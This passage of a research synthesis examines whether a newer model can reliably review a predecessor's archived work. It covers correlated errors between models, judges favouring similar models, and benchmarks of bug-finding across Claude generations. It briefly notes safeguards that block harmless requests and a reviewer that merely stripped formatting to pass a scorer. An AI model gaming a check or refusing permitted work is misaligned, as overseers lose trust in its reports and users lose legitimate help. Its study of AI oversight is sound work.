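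Qwen3 reviewing Qwen2.5 would be the closest match to a newer model reviewing its predecessor. The study includes such pairs but averages their results with those of pairs whose models come from unrelated developers, and it doesn't report them separately, even in its appendices. It does provide two pieces of indirect evidence about how they might perform.

Similarity between models mattered even across families. The researchers turned each model's solutions into numerical representations of their meaning and measured how close different models' representations were. Reviewers accepted more wrong answers from authors whose solutions resembled their own, and the gains from cross-family review fell as similarity rose. If a successor reasons much like its predecessor, the gain from having it review the predecessor's work should be below the cross-family average.

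The other clue is how often the models check their work while writing. The researchers searched for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers but only 1–2% of those from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. This may explain why Qwen3 gained so little from reviewing itself, since any errors left in its answers had often survived a check already. Qwen2.5 had rarely checked its answers, so Qwen3 may have had more errors to find in them. That advantage would be smaller for a later pair of older and newer models if both checked their work as they wrote.

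The gain also depended on the kind of task, and mathematics and logic problems benefited most from review. A reviewer can check a sudoku grid against the rules, but to check a factual claim it must know the fact or look it up. On this evidence, Sonnet 5.5's review of a calculation should be more useful than its review of an unsourced report, unless it can look up the facts.

### Frontier models and longer work

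Both studies used short problems with known answers, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The closest later test with frontier models is the contest-programming experiment by Xiang and colleagues, who also had Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each review its own drafts. Dividing the fixes by the number of wrong drafts, and the breakages by the number of correct ones, gives these rates:

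| Author | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) |

The results fit the older finding that a stronger author's errors are harder to catch. Neither reviewer fixed more than three of Opus's ten failures, although ten is a small sample and those problems may have been the hardest. GPT-5.5 fixed most of its own failures without a stronger model, so only part of the improvement from Opus's reviews came from its greater ability. Opus also spent more than twice as long on its first drafts, and the researchers suspect it had already caught most of the errors a reviewer could find by reading.

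Not every fix improved the reasoning. In one case, the scoring software couldn't read a program because of the formatting marks around it, and the reviewer removed them.

Frontier models also make mistakes when they review long proofs by weaker authors. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 judged 48 proofs that GPT-OSS, a much weaker model from the same developer, had written for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 were wrong, and GPT-5 accepted seven of them. Its catch rate was high, at 85%, but every proof it accepted was wrong, so the residual error rate was 100%. The company could have a milder version of this problem with a group of files that Sonnet 4.5 nearly always got wrong.

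Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had 20 models grade solutions to problems from the same competition on its scale of 0 to 7. They produced 48 solutions with known faults by inserting errors, such as a lemma applied without justification, into correct solutions. Two experts' grades for the solutions were within a point of each other 85% of the time. No model's grades were as close to the human grades as the experts' grades were to each other.

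*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a test of a reviewer must use the author model's own errors rather than planted ones like these, because a reviewer can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones the author model tends to make. The company should therefore test Sonnet 5.5 on real mistakes from the archive as well as planted ones. The test can include every bug already found and traced to Sonnet 4.5.

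### When review makes the work worse

A reviewer that rewrites files can leave an archive worse off even if it finds most of the errors. If Opus reviewed an archive of 10,000 files, 1,000 of them wrong, and fixed and broke files at the same rates as it did with GPT-5.5's drafts, it would fix about 788 and break about 542, a net improvement of about 246. If only 200 files were wrong, it would fix about 158 and break about 590, a net loss of about 432.

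In general, if a reviewer fixes a share *a* of wrong files and breaks a share *b* of correct ones, rewriting helps only when the starting error rate is above

*b* / (*a* + *b*).

With Opus's rates, the threshold is about 7%. This estimate is rough because it is based on five broken programs and a reviewer that could not run the code. The threshold matters to the company because most files in a working archive are probably correct, and a careless rewrite can break any of them.

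Older and smaller models can break many more correct answers. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models revise their own answers. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 25.5 percentage points on school mathematics problems, even though it turned 19.1% of its correct answers into wrong ones. At that rate, a reviewer would break about 1,700 of the 9,000 correct files in the company's main example, leaving more wrong files than before even if it fixed all 1,000 wrong ones. Zhang also tried revising only the answers that looked doubtful. That helped in some settings, but in others it was better to keep every first answer or accept every revision.

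The damage can come from different steps. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) describes models' revisions of their own answers as closer to writing a new answer than to correcting the old one. When the researchers told models which answers needed changing, they found that some models had mainly struggled to find the errors, while others struggled to produce better answers. The weak step also varied by task.

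In the contest programs that Xiang and colleagues read by hand, helpful reviews tended to repair one detail and keep the rest of the draft, while harmful reviews tended to start over. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced Opus's working method for finding medians with one that failed the tests. The instructions may have encouraged rewriting, since the reviewer had to return a complete program whether or not it had found a fault. The researchers propose asking the reviewer to decide first whether to intervene, and to keep the author's structure when in doubt, but they have not tested this.

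Repeated review can have a similar effect. IBM Think's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026) describes an informal experiment by the startup TryAI, in which four recent models drew copies of two famous paintings and could check and revise their work without limit. A program scored how closely each drawing matched the original. All eight final drawings scored lower than an earlier version of the same drawing. Gemini 3.6 Flash checked its Mona Lisa 22 times, but the score peaked at about the fifth check.

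We should expect some decline from the peak, because the best of 22 scores will rarely be the last. The models were also revising their own drawings, which is very different from reviewing a predecessor's code. But the experiment illustrates a simple precaution. If the company keeps the old version of each file, it can test both versions and restore the old one if the new one is worse.

### What the reviewer is asked

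The question a reviewer is asked can change the result more than the choice of model. In Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, a programmer had five frontier models write code that tends to fail in production and then review it themselves, over 3,000 trials. The models caught the serious failure 13% of the time when he asked for a general review, and every time when he asked about the specific situation in which the code would fail.

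One task was to write a function that retries a request when another company's server is down. The models' code waited longer after each failure, which is good practice, but every copy of the program waited the same amount of time. After an outage, thousands of copies could send requests to the server at once and bring it down again. In a general review, the models noticed this problem 4% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. When the programmer asked what would happen if 1,000 clients used the code at once, the models explained the problem and recommended adding a random delay.

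The models did worst on faults that depended on how people would run the code. One was in a scheduler that works on one server but emails every customer twice if the company runs two copies of it. Four of the five models never mentioned this problem in a general review, and the fifth did so 8% of the time.

This was an informal test of models reviewing their own work, and a specific question reveals much of the answer. But specific questions are easier to ask in a later review. By 2026 the company knows which of its systems failed during the year and why, so it can turn each incident into a question and ask Sonnet 5.5 that question about every similar file.

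Specific questions can also produce false alarms, because a model asked how code will fail may invent a failure. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) compared three kinds of prompt on five models and found that models often judged correct code to violate its requirements. Prompts that reduced wrong rejections increased wrong acceptances, and vice versa. The company should therefore try each question on files it knows are sound and count how many the model flags.

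Better instructions sometimes improve reviewing overall. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models at checking competition proofs, but up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. With more suitable prompts, Qwen3.5-35B performed as well as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models may therefore seem better at reviewing partly because they cope better with vague instructions.

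Ospanov and colleagues improved grading by having a model argue for every possible grade from 0 to 7 and then judge how fair each argument is. The method returns most often to the grades that look promising or uncertain. Agreement with human grades was 26.4% higher than with the best earlier method they tested. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) report that successive Claude models found more bugs in code review tests. In the same study, prompts that encouraged the reviewer to explore the code further raised performance by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more. Using several agents raised it by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much.

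Models can also miss errors in work that appears to be their own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a study by Tsui in which models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors when the researcher presented them as someone else's. Giving an old file to a new model avoids this problem, unless the file appears in the conversation as the new model's earlier reply.

Telling reviewers to be hostile doesn't guarantee that they will catch errors either. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 AI agents, some of them told to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw. They believed an attacker could decrypt messages by watching how the software responded to altered ones. One practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

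## Measurements of errors that models share

The agents that unanimously reported a flaw in OpenSSL all made the same mistake, so their agreement was very weak evidence. The company faces a similar risk when it relies on Sonnet 5.5's approval of Sonnet 4.5's work or pays for a second reviewer. The more often models make the same mistakes, the weaker their agreement is as evidence.

### What a second opinion adds

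Suppose two reviewing models each miss 30% of the 1,000 wrong files in an archive. If their misses are independent, both miss the same 90 files (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%). If their misses overlap completely, both miss the same 300 files, and the second reviewer catches no errors that the first missed.

Most real pairs fall somewhere between. If each reviewer misses a share *m*, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ* (0 if independent, 1 if identical), then

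share missed by both = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

At a correlation of 0.4, both reviewers miss 17.4% of the errors, or 174 files.

The same reasoning applies to an author and a reviewer if the reviewer redoes the work and compares answers. Suppose Sonnet 4.5 sorted 10,000 complaints into three categories and got 1,000 wrong, while Sonnet 5.5 would get 500 wrong. The table compares two extremes. In the first, the models' errors are independent, and when both are wrong they pick the same wrong label half the time. In the second, Sonnet 5.5 gets a complaint wrong only if Sonnet 4.5 also did, and it picks the same wrong label.

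| | Independent errors | Sonnet 5.5 repeats old errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels it flags | 975 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Correct labels it flags | 450 of 9,000 | 0 of 9,000 |
| Wrong labels among those it accepts | 25 of 8,575 (0.3%) | 500 of 9,500 (5.3%) |

Sonnet 5.5 is equally accurate in both columns. The review in the second column would probably impress the company more, because every flag points to a real error, but it leaves 20 times as many wrong labels in place.

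### How often models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

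They then estimated how a pair's characteristics affected this rate, in percentage points:

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

The last row adds the effects of each model's accuracy to the extra effect when both are accurate. On HELM, accuracy had a far larger effect than a shared developer. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

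The pattern also appeared in a task that depends on judgement. When 20 models rated how well résumés suited job descriptions, their deviations from human ratings were strongly correlated. The correlation was about 0.65 between models of average accuracy from different developers.

Kim and colleagues also graded models using another model's answers as the answer key, which is close to having a newer model review an older one by redoing its work. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake. The overstatement was often larger when both models came from the same developer. If the company estimated Sonnet 4.5's error rate this way, the estimate for the archive could be too low.

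### Why accurate models seem to agree

Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared would agree. A CAPA score of 0 means the pair agrees no more often than that, and 1 means the two models always agree. CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, where available, so a narrow preference affects the score less than a confident one.

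For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on 81.3% of them. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 90%, their CAPA is 0.46, counting only their chosen answers. For two models that are each right half the time, chance agreement is 33%, so agreeing on 90% gives a CAPA of 0.85.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and the researchers did not establish its cause.

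They also had nine models judge 39 models' written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors were more similar to their own. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84 and remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The leniency towards a model's own family that Lu and colleagues measured may therefore be part of a broader preference for similar models.

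### Shared errors in current models

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better response in each of 400 pairs from a general test set and 300 from a safety test set. On the general set, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly 91–93% of the time. But when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the researchers' formula, the three models together supplied only as much evidence as 1.4 independent models.

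Some of this overlap comes from pairs that are hard for every strong model. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty as measured by six frontier models, the average correlation between those models fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. Adjusting for what weaker models found difficult made almost no difference. An error that both reviewers miss stays in the company's archive whether or not difficulty explains the overlap.

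Switching to another developer's model does not reliably prevent shared errors. The frontier models' errors correlated at 0.42 across developers and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found slightly higher correlations within families than across them, at 0.53 versus 0.46 on one set of tasks and 0.40 versus 0.38 on another. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different judges with the most similar errors came from separate families, Gemma and Qwen. Replacing a judge helped most when the new one made different errors, whatever its family, though the study compared only six arrangements.

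Large groups of models can share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%). Based on correlations between pairs of models, the expected share was only 2.3%. The result rests on just those 17 problems, but it suggests that adding reviewers may help less than pairwise measurements imply.

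Models also share errors in forecasts and estimates, which are common in business reports. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64–0.67 for small models making rough numerical estimates. If Sonnet 5.5 arrives at the same market forecast as Sonnet 4.5, the company should be only slightly more confident in that forecast.

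### A strong model and its weaker predecessor

We can't infer from the similarity between two strong models how similar a strong model is to its weaker predecessor. Goel and colleagues measured their trend only among models of roughly equal accuracy. Hossain and colleagues also paired the six frontier models with five much weaker ones, small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B. The errors of the frontier models and the small models correlated at only 0.07 on the general set and 0.17 on the safety set.

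These low correlations can be misleading, because two models with very different error rates cannot have highly correlated errors. On the general set, the highest possible correlation was about 0.5. A reviewer's value depends more directly on how many of the author's errors it also makes. We can estimate this from the average accuracies and correlations:

| First model | Second model | First model's errors that the second also makes: general set | Safety set |
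|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Frontier | 54% | 61% |
| Small open | Frontier | About 14% | About 43% |

The frontier models avoided most of the small models' errors on the general set, but far fewer on the safety set, where they were right only 68% of the time. Even a large advantage in general ability may therefore be of limited help with subjects the newer model finds difficult. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are much closer in ability than the models in these pairs and come from the same developer, so they probably share more errors.

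*Feedback Friction* (2025) has a small amount of data on an actual predecessor and its successors. In an experiment on how models use feedback, it compares the failures of Llama 3.3 with those of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Together, the three models failed on 14 different questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. Llama 3.3 shared eight of these failures with Scout and nine with Maverick, and all three models shared five.

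Those counts mean that Llama 3.3 failed on 12 to 14 questions, so each successor failed on between 57% and 75% of the questions its predecessor had missed. The successors added at most two failures of their own, which is close to the second column of the complaints example. However, AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, so two models can miss the same question with different answers, and comparing those answers would still show that at least one is wrong. Shared failures were also much rarer on other tasks. Of the questions that at least one of the three models missed, all three missed 6.9% on a graduate-level science test and 0.7% in five-digit multiplication.

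*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) includes a comparison of Claude Sonnet 5 and the newer Sonnet 5.5 on engineering problems altered to have no valid answer. In 24 comparisons where both models replied, Sonnet 5.5 rejected the problem 19 times when Sonnet 5 did not, and the reverse never happened. Sonnet 5.5 therefore avoided at least 79% of Sonnet 5's errors, although the problems came from only five designs.

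Two other studies look at kinds of mistakes instead of individual answers. *ProbeLLM* (2026) traces OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. The average error rate on its tests fell from 75% to 29%, and the number of distinct groups of failures fell from 16 to 5. Some weaknesses still persisted across generations. *CritICL* (2026) finds that weaker and stronger models in the same family tend to share their most common kinds of failure, more so than models from different families. It compares models of different sizes, so it is only indirect evidence about successive releases.

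When the company tests Sonnet 4.5 on tasks with known answers before retiring the model, it can also run Sonnet 5.5 on those tasks and count how many of Sonnet 4.5's errors it repeats. If Sonnet 4.5 makes 50 errors and Sonnet 5.5 gives the same wrong answer on 20 of them, a review that only redoes the work and compares answers would catch the other 30, or 60%.

### Can a successor inherit errors?

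Successive models can share errors because they learned from the same sources. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) found that developers had reused data across generations of the Llama, GPT and Phi models, although recent documents disclose much less about training. Developers also collect new text from the web, which now includes the output of older models. If people published reports by Sonnet 4.5 that repeated a false claim, a later model could learn the claim from them.

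Earlier research found that models get worse when each generation trains only on text from the previous one, and that rare material tends to disappear first. Keeping some of the original human data in each round limits the damage. Vu and colleagues studied a more realistic case, in which several developers train models on a mixture of their own data, shared public data and output from one another's models. Using a mathematical model and experiments with language models, they found that this mixture can let a model learn things from another developer's private data, but can also make the models more alike. A successor could therefore have learned more than its predecessor and still share more of its errors with other current models.

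Gwern, who writes essays on AI and statistics, argues in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* that training on older models' output need not do harm. He gives several reasons:

- Old output can preserve information from private or deleted data that the new model would never otherwise see.
- People select, edit and correct it, and a correction teaches the new model what was wrong.
- It can contain the results of expensive computation, such as chess moves found by a search program.
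- A model that has seen many of an older model's mistakes may learn to recognise that model's writing and treat it with caution.

The last reason is especially relevant to a reassessment because it would make a successor a better reviewer of its predecessor. But nobody has noticed most of the errors still in the company's archive, so copies of them in the training data would come without corrections.

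Goel and colleagues trained stronger models (7–9 billion parameters) on labels from weaker ones (1–3 billion) across 15 language tasks, and found that the stronger models didn't simply copy the weaker ones' mistakes. The stronger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the weaker models' 79.2%. The researchers also looked at questions that the weaker model got wrong but the stronger one got right when trained on correct labels. The stronger model still got 71.9% of these right when trained on the weaker model's labels instead. It gained more from the training when the two models' mistakes were less similar.

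### When models find different faults

A comparison by the software security firm Echo seems to support the opposite conclusion. In November 2026, Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source packages for security flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and problems an attacker could not reach, which left 121 distinct potential issues. Only one of these was flagged by all three models, while 20 were flagged by two and 100 by just one.

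Echo is a vendor in the field, and it ran each model only once. False alarms may also explain part of the low overlap, since models can report different nonexistent flaws in the same code. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Echo ran automated tests on 55 findings rated high or critical, and 42 passed. It did not test findings rated medium or low, and the project maintainers had not confirmed the results. The models also differed on what counts as a flaw. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical, while GPT-5.6 Sol classified the same behaviour as documented and not a bug.

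Incomplete searches could produce almost the same numbers. Suppose the packages contain 314 real flaws and each model independently finds a random 15% of them. Together, the models would find about 121 flaws (one found by all three, 18 by two and 102 by only one) and miss the other 61%. Echo's result therefore doesn't show that the models have complementary strengths, though a second search could still be worth running.

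The comparison also measures something different from the studies of shared errors. Kim and colleagues had an answer key, so they could count the questions that two models both got wrong. Echo had no complete list of flaws, so a flaw that all three models missed does not appear in its results. On a test, every model answers the same questions, but in an open-ended search, models may also miss flaws because they looked in different places.

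The security consultancy SRLabs likewise found that four models reported different kinds of vulnerability in two codebases, and that even a much smaller second model found some that the first had missed. For the company's code, a second model is mainly useful for finding more possible faults for someone to test. If both models report no problems in a file, that is much weaker evidence that the file is sound.

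## Successive generations given the same material to review

The company can't tell how much to trust a clean report on a file unless it knows how many faults the reviewing model usually misses. It can estimate this by giving several generations of models the same code, containing faults that people later found and fixed, and counting how many each model finds. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested nine Claude models this way.

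### Twenty-one known bugs

A logic bug occurs when software breaks a rule it should follow, often one that nobody wrote down. For example, a program that saves a picture and loads it again should return the same picture. If one row of pixels comes back in the wrong colour, the program doesn't crash, so tools that look for crashes won't detect the bug.

The test used 21 logic bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression tools zstd and Brotli. The researchers gave each model the source code from before the bug was fixed, but not the patch that fixed it. The model had to work out what the code should do, find where it failed, and submit inputs that would expose the failure. The researchers then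 ran each input on the unpatched and patched versions and counted the bug as rediscovered if the results differed.

This method doesn't require anyone to judge the model's explanation, but the researchers had to assume that a model whose input worked had also understood the bug. The scoring was also generous, because a model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run with no penalty for wrong ones and needed to succeed in only one of three runs. A model with a 30% chance of finding a bug in a single run would have a 66% chance of finding it at least once in three.

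Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. These models differ in more than generation. Opus 4.5 belongs to the same series as Sonnet 4.5 but is larger and more expensive, and Mythos is a separate product line. Sonnet 5.5, the replacement Anthropic recommends for Sonnet 4.5, could improve on the older model's result by much less than Mythos 5.2 did.

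The company may not be able to use Mythos 5.2 anyway. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations must apply for access to Mythos, while everyone can use Fable, the same underlying model with extra safeguards against misuse. These safeguards can interfere with a review. Anthropic acknowledged that the earlier Fable 5.1's safeguards would block some harmless requests.

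### How much of the gain is memory?

A newer model may have read about an old bug and its fix during training. To check for this contamination, the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it any code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Sonnet 5 recalled three, but it was about as likely to claim to remember a bug that the researchers had invented, so it was probably guessing. Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, and at most one of the 11 disclosed after that.

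No model recognised nine of the bugs, and these are the fairest basis for comparing generations. Subtracting them from the total gives the results for the other 12:

| Model | All 21 bugs | 12 bugs that at least one model recognised | Nine bugs that no model recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1 (5%) | 1 (8%) | 0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 5 (24%) | 4 (33%) | 1 (11%) |
| Mythos 5.2 | 15 (71%) | 10 (83%) | 5 (56%) |

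Most of the gain remains, with Mythos 5.2's lead shrinking from 67 percentage points to 56 over Sonnet 4.5 and from 48 to 44 over Opus 4.5. But these figures come from only nine bugs. Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5.2 made six finds between them, and if those finds had been divided at random, Mythos 5.2 would have had five or more about 7% of the time. The lead over Sonnet 4.5 is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce one that large about 1.5% of the time.

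Memory may explain less of Mythos 5.2's high score on the other 12 bugs than it seems to. Opus 4.5 recalled none of them, yet it also did better on those 12 than on the nine, so they may be easier. But the recall test could miss some contamination, because a model that can't name a bug when asked may still recognise it in the code, or may have learned the corrected version and notice the difference.

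The company's private files are unlikely to be in any model's training data, so its reviewer will get little help from memory. The company should therefore give more weight to the figure of five out of nine than to the figure of 15 out of 21.

### Supplying the intended rule

The researchers also ran the test with Claude Mythos 5 after telling it the rule that the code should obey. They compared four ways of using the model:

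| Method | How it works | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | The model reads the code, forms a suspicion and tests it | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | The model argues in prose that the code obeys its rules, and looks for a step that fails | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | A program works out which inputs lead down each path through the code | 0 | 13 by reading, of which the program confirmed 2 |
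| Fuzzing | A program tries a large number of varied inputs | 0 | 1 |

In code review, Mythos 5 missed ten bugs without the rule and one with it, so its main difficulty was working out what the code was supposed to do. The rule also helped more than using a newer model did, since Mythos 5 found 20 bugs with the rule and Mythos 5.2 found 15 without it. If the company still has the original instructions for a file, adding them to the review could help more than paying for the latest model.

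However, the researchers knew where each bug was, and giving a reviewer a rule that the code is known to break is a strong hint. In practice, a specification might contain 500 rules, and the reviewer would have to check all of them to find the three that the code breaks. The specific questions in Vagabond Research's trials similarly revealed much of the answer. The rule might also lead a model to recall a bug from its training data. The scores of 20 and 21 are therefore closer to the best a reviewer could do than to what the company should expect.

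A model that isn't given a rule has to infer one, and it can infer the wrong one. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had Claude infer rules from the names, comments and documentation in popular Python packages, then write tests for violations. Claude found that a function in the numerical library NumPy sometimes returned negative numbers when drawing from a distribution with only positive values. NumPy's maintainers accepted the bug report, but Claude's proposed fix was wrong and the researchers had to write another.

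Claude reported that a function for calculating Easter in the date library python-dateutil sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function was using the older Julian calendar. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which rule is right. In the company's archive, the people who asked for a file may have left, and the retired model can't explain what it was trying to do.

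### Bugs outside the benchmark

In Anthropic's benchmark runs, the models also found 316 distinct bugs beyond the original 21, all in old versions of the projects. The researchers used a language model to verify the findings and remove duplicates. Maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of the bugs, which is good evidence that those were real. Anthropic was reporting the other 127, and until the maintainers respond, the main evidence for them is one model's judgement of another's work. If the two models make the same mistakes, some of the 127 may not be bugs.

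Any of the 127 previously unreported findings that prove to be real bugs would be especially useful for comparing generations, because no model could have read a public report of them. Counting how many each model found would avoid most of the contamination problem.

In a separate round of testing, the researchers looked for new bugs in current software. They found a flaw that could let a chip with the Caliptra security component run unverified firmware, and another that could give an ordinary macOS user full control of the machine. They also found more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether certain programs are safe to run in the kernel. Reviewers can therefore find serious faults in code that specialists have relied on for years.

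### How close this comes to a reassessment

Anthropic's study is most relevant to old reviews. Suppose the company had Sonnet 4.5 review its code in 2025 and kept the reports. Sonnet 4.5 found only one of 21 logic bugs in the study, so its reports that list no logic bugs are weak evidence that the code had none. A more capable model would probably find faults that those reviews missed.

The study is less relevant to code that Sonnet 4.5 wrote. SQLite and the other projects are established public software, which newer models have probably seen many times in training. Sonnet 4.5's code may contain different kinds of faults, and the newer model will not have seen it before.

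The study also gives no false alarm rate for a whole archive, because every case contained a known bug. Researchers could estimate one by also giving each model the patched code and counting how often it still reported the bug. Other reports on the patched code would be harder to classify, because the patch fixes only one bug and there may be many more, given the 316 extra finds.

### Repeated scans of Firefox and curl

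Mozilla has had successive Claude models search Firefox for security flaws. OpenNET's *При помощи AI-модели Mythos выявлены 23 тысячи уязвимостей в открытом ПО* reports that an early version of Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. Crosley's *When your agent finds a vulnerability* (2026) gives a count similar to Opus 4.6's, 22, for a Claude scan before Mythos was announced.

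The tenfold increase doesn't measure how much better Mythos was at reviewing the same code. Some of the 271 flaws may have been in code that Mozilla added later, or in parts of the browser that the first scan didn't cover. Mozilla may also have spent more on the second scan. If all 271 were already in the code that Opus 4.6 examined, that model had caught only about 9% of the known flaws (27 of 298), and Firefox would be a striking example of a newer model finding what an older one had missed.

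The result for curl, a widely used data transfer tool, was very different. Its developers had been using AI tools from five companies for eight to ten months and had fixed 200 to 300 bugs, according to etn.se's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*. Mythos then searched the 176,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The developers rejected four of them, according to Root.cz's *Mythos našel v nástrojích Curl jen jedinou málo závažnou bezpečnostní chybu*. Three described behaviour that the documentation already covered, and one was an ordinary bug with no effect on security. The fifth was a real flaw of low severity. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos found problems at a much higher rate than earlier tools.

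We can't tell from the curl scan whether few flaws were left or Mythos missed many. If few were left, the same could happen to the company after several rounds of review, as each new model finds fewer flaws and a larger share of its flags are false.

### Do newer models raise fewer false alarms?

Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities that Mythos reported in other projects and judged 1,726 of them (91%) to be real, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). By comparison, Maaz and colleagues checked 50 of the 984 bug reports that their tool produced with the older Claude Opus 4.1, and 56% were valid.

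That difference cannot all be credited to the newer model. The 1,900 were probably not a random sample, and choosing the best reports has a large effect even when the model stays the same. When Maaz and colleagues had Opus 4.1 score its own reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid. The two projects also looked for different kinds of bugs.

Two smaller comparisons gave successive models the same task. Materialize's *Finding Bugs using LLMs* reports that in limited trials on the company's database software, Opus 4.7 found no more bugs than Opus 4.6 but raised fewer false alarms. Opus 4.7 read more of the surrounding code to check that each bug could really occur, which used far more tokens, the units of text that determine the price. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports a test in which 13 Anthropic models examined a piece of code that appears to pass a user's input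 straight into a database query but discards the input a few lines later. Opus 4.6 clearly recognised that the code was safe, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5 were borderline. Both comparisons suggest improvement, but the first is informal and the second uses a single piece of code.

A model with a high catch rate can also have a high false alarm rate. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cites research on models similar to Mythos. The models that detected nearly every real bug also reported plausible but nonexistent bugs in code that developers had already fixed.

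Newer models can also misjudge how serious a real flaw is. Mythos rated eight of 27 published vulnerabilities critical, and only one kept that rating after independent review. One of the others, in the workflow software Temporal Server, could be exploited only by an attacker who already held a privileged internal credential, which is hard to determine from source code. If the company sorts Sonnet 5.5's findings by the model's own severity ratings, it may spend its time on less serious ones.

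### Better models, larger budgets and better tools

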